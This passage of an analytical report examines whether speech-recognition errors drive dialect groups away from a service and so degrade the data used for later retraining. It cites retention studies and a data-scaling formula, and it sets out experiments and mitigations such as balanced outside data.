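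*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, changed its recommendations to penalize images that people opened and closed within a second. Overall results on the home page improved, but retention among less active users started to fall. The one-second cutoff was wrong for these users, who often went on to do something useful after a shorter look. With a half-second cutoff for less active users, the trends were positive for both groups.

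In this real case, the average result improved while the result for one part of the population got worse. However, the groups differed in how often they used the site, not in dialect or demographics. The effects were also small. Another change to the ranking raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1 percent.

### Other reasons for low use

A group may use a service less because it is too expensive, doesn't run on their phones, or isn't something they need. A count of current users can't distinguish these causes from bad service. Suppose group A has 10,000 users and group B has 5,000. Under the retention equation, this gap could arise because B's users leave twice as fast, or because half as many join and they stay just as long. A better model would fix the first problem, and a lower price might fix the second.

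Price and quality can also overlap as causes. *HealMed*'s results suggest that a clinic that chooses a cheaper open model may give its Zulu speakers much worse answers than its English speakers. But Liang and Wassink found that 63 percent of their participants would pay for a recognizer that worked better for diverse dialects, so price is not the whole explanation, at least among regular users.

None of the studies of continued use described here compares departures between language or dialect groups while holding price and access constant. The claim that a service's errors make one dialect group leave faster than others is therefore plausible but largely untested.

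### What lost users do to the training data

*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which poor performance leads to less use and less data, but only as a possibility. Persistent accent gaps aren't evidence of this cycle either, because inadequate testing alone can make them last for years, even if no users leave. Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their systems, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' reports considered a range of accents. They also compared systems from different organizations rather than following one company's model as it was retrained on data from its own users.

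Research on Jamaican Patois gives a rough idea of how much lost data could matter. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites a formula by Madden and colleagues for a recognizer's error rate on this language:

$$\text{WER} = 158.06 \times M^{-0.255} \times D^{-0.269},$$

where M is the size of the model and D is the amount of training data. Halving the data raises the error rate by about 20 percent, for example from 30 to 36 percent of words. Losing nine tenths of it would raise the error rate to 56 percent. Madden and colleagues fitted the formula to recordings that they had collected for research, so applying it to departing users is only an extrapolation.

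Users can also keep using a product but stop providing data on their usual speech, as one speaker did by switching to an American accent to set a timer. In Liang and Wassink's Atlanta sample, 58 percent said they changed the way they spoke when a speech recognizer failed. One participant from the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. This loss of data would not show up in a company's retention figures.

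### Following the whole loop

No field study seems to have followed the whole loop over several retrainings. The table lists what the closest ones measured.

| Study | Groups compared | Continued use | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Two assigned dialects | Stated intention | Simulated |
| Metzger and colleagues | Many accents | Not measured | 16 systems from different organizations |
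| Haddad and colleagues | None | Observed | Not studied |
| Zhu and colleagues | None | Observed | Once, on users' data |
| Wang, Ryzner and colleagues | More and less active users | Observed | Effect on later data not studied |

For every round, a complete study would need:

- the number of people in each group who joined, left and returned;
- the amount of training data from each group, and how much of it came from the service's own users;
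- the model's errors on a fixed set of requests from all prospective users, since departures can hide errors among those who remain;
- people's reasons for leaving, including price and competing services.

It would also need people's consent to record which group they belong to.

To test the feedback loop between model performance and who stays, a company would have to split its users at random and retrain two models separately, each only on data from its own half. One could use average-loss training and the other a method meant to protect small groups. An ordinary A/B test isn't enough, even if it runs for a year. It measures how people react to two models, but the company usually then trains the next model on data from both groups.

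Such an experiment would have to be large. If group B made up 5 percent of users, a test the size of the one by Zhu and colleagues would include only about 335 group B users in each arm. Assuming about half of them normally return, the test could reliably detect only a difference in return rates of about 11 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference of 2.6 points would take about 116,000 total users per arm.

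The gap might also take a long time to grow. In the mean-estimation example, a gap of one percentage point took 31 rounds to grow past 20 points. That is about seven months if the company retrains its model every week, but more than 15 years if it releases two models a year.

### What weakens or strengthens the loop

The simplest way to weaken the loop is to train on data that doesn't come from current users. A company can buy or commission recordings, and three quarters of Liang and Wassink's participants were willing to provide voice samples. Fairly small collections can make a large difference. Madden and colleagues trained a medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, on about 43 hours of Jamaican Patois and got its error rate down to 30 percent, compared with 89 percent for a larger version without this training.

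The mean-estimation example shows how outside data affects stability. With retention exp(−R), a small gap between the groups grew by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, per round. Now suppose a fraction f of the weight in training goes to outside data with equal amounts from each group. The growth factor becomes

$$\frac{3-2f}{e},$$

which is below 1 once f is above about 14 percent. The company doesn't have to replace most of its user data to stop a small gap from growing.

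But the outside data must be balanced. If 90 percent of it comes from group A and the company uses nothing else, the model stays at θ = 0.8 no matter who leaves, and B's risk is 3.24 from the start. If the company instead weights this data and its users' data equally, and the users are evenly split at first, B's risk starts at 1.96 and climbs to about 3.6 as B's share of users falls to about 1 percent.

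Pretraining on public text and recordings has the same limitation. Whisper learned from about 680,000 hours of speech, so losing some users of one product would hardly change its training data. However, *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that these recordings mostly contain a few dominant varieties of speech. In systems like this, a performance gap between groups is more likely to persist than to grow as users leave. Departures can affect the model again when a company adjusts it using its own users' behaviour, as Zhu and colleagues did with their chatbot.

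A lack of alternatives also weakens the feedback loop. People who must use a speech recognizer at work keep using it even when it makes many errors, so their speech stays in the data as long as they don't change how they talk. The next model can then learn from that speech, although a model trained to minimize average loss may still serve a small group poorly. The loop is probably strongest for an optional product that has good competitors, learns mainly from its own users and is retrained often.
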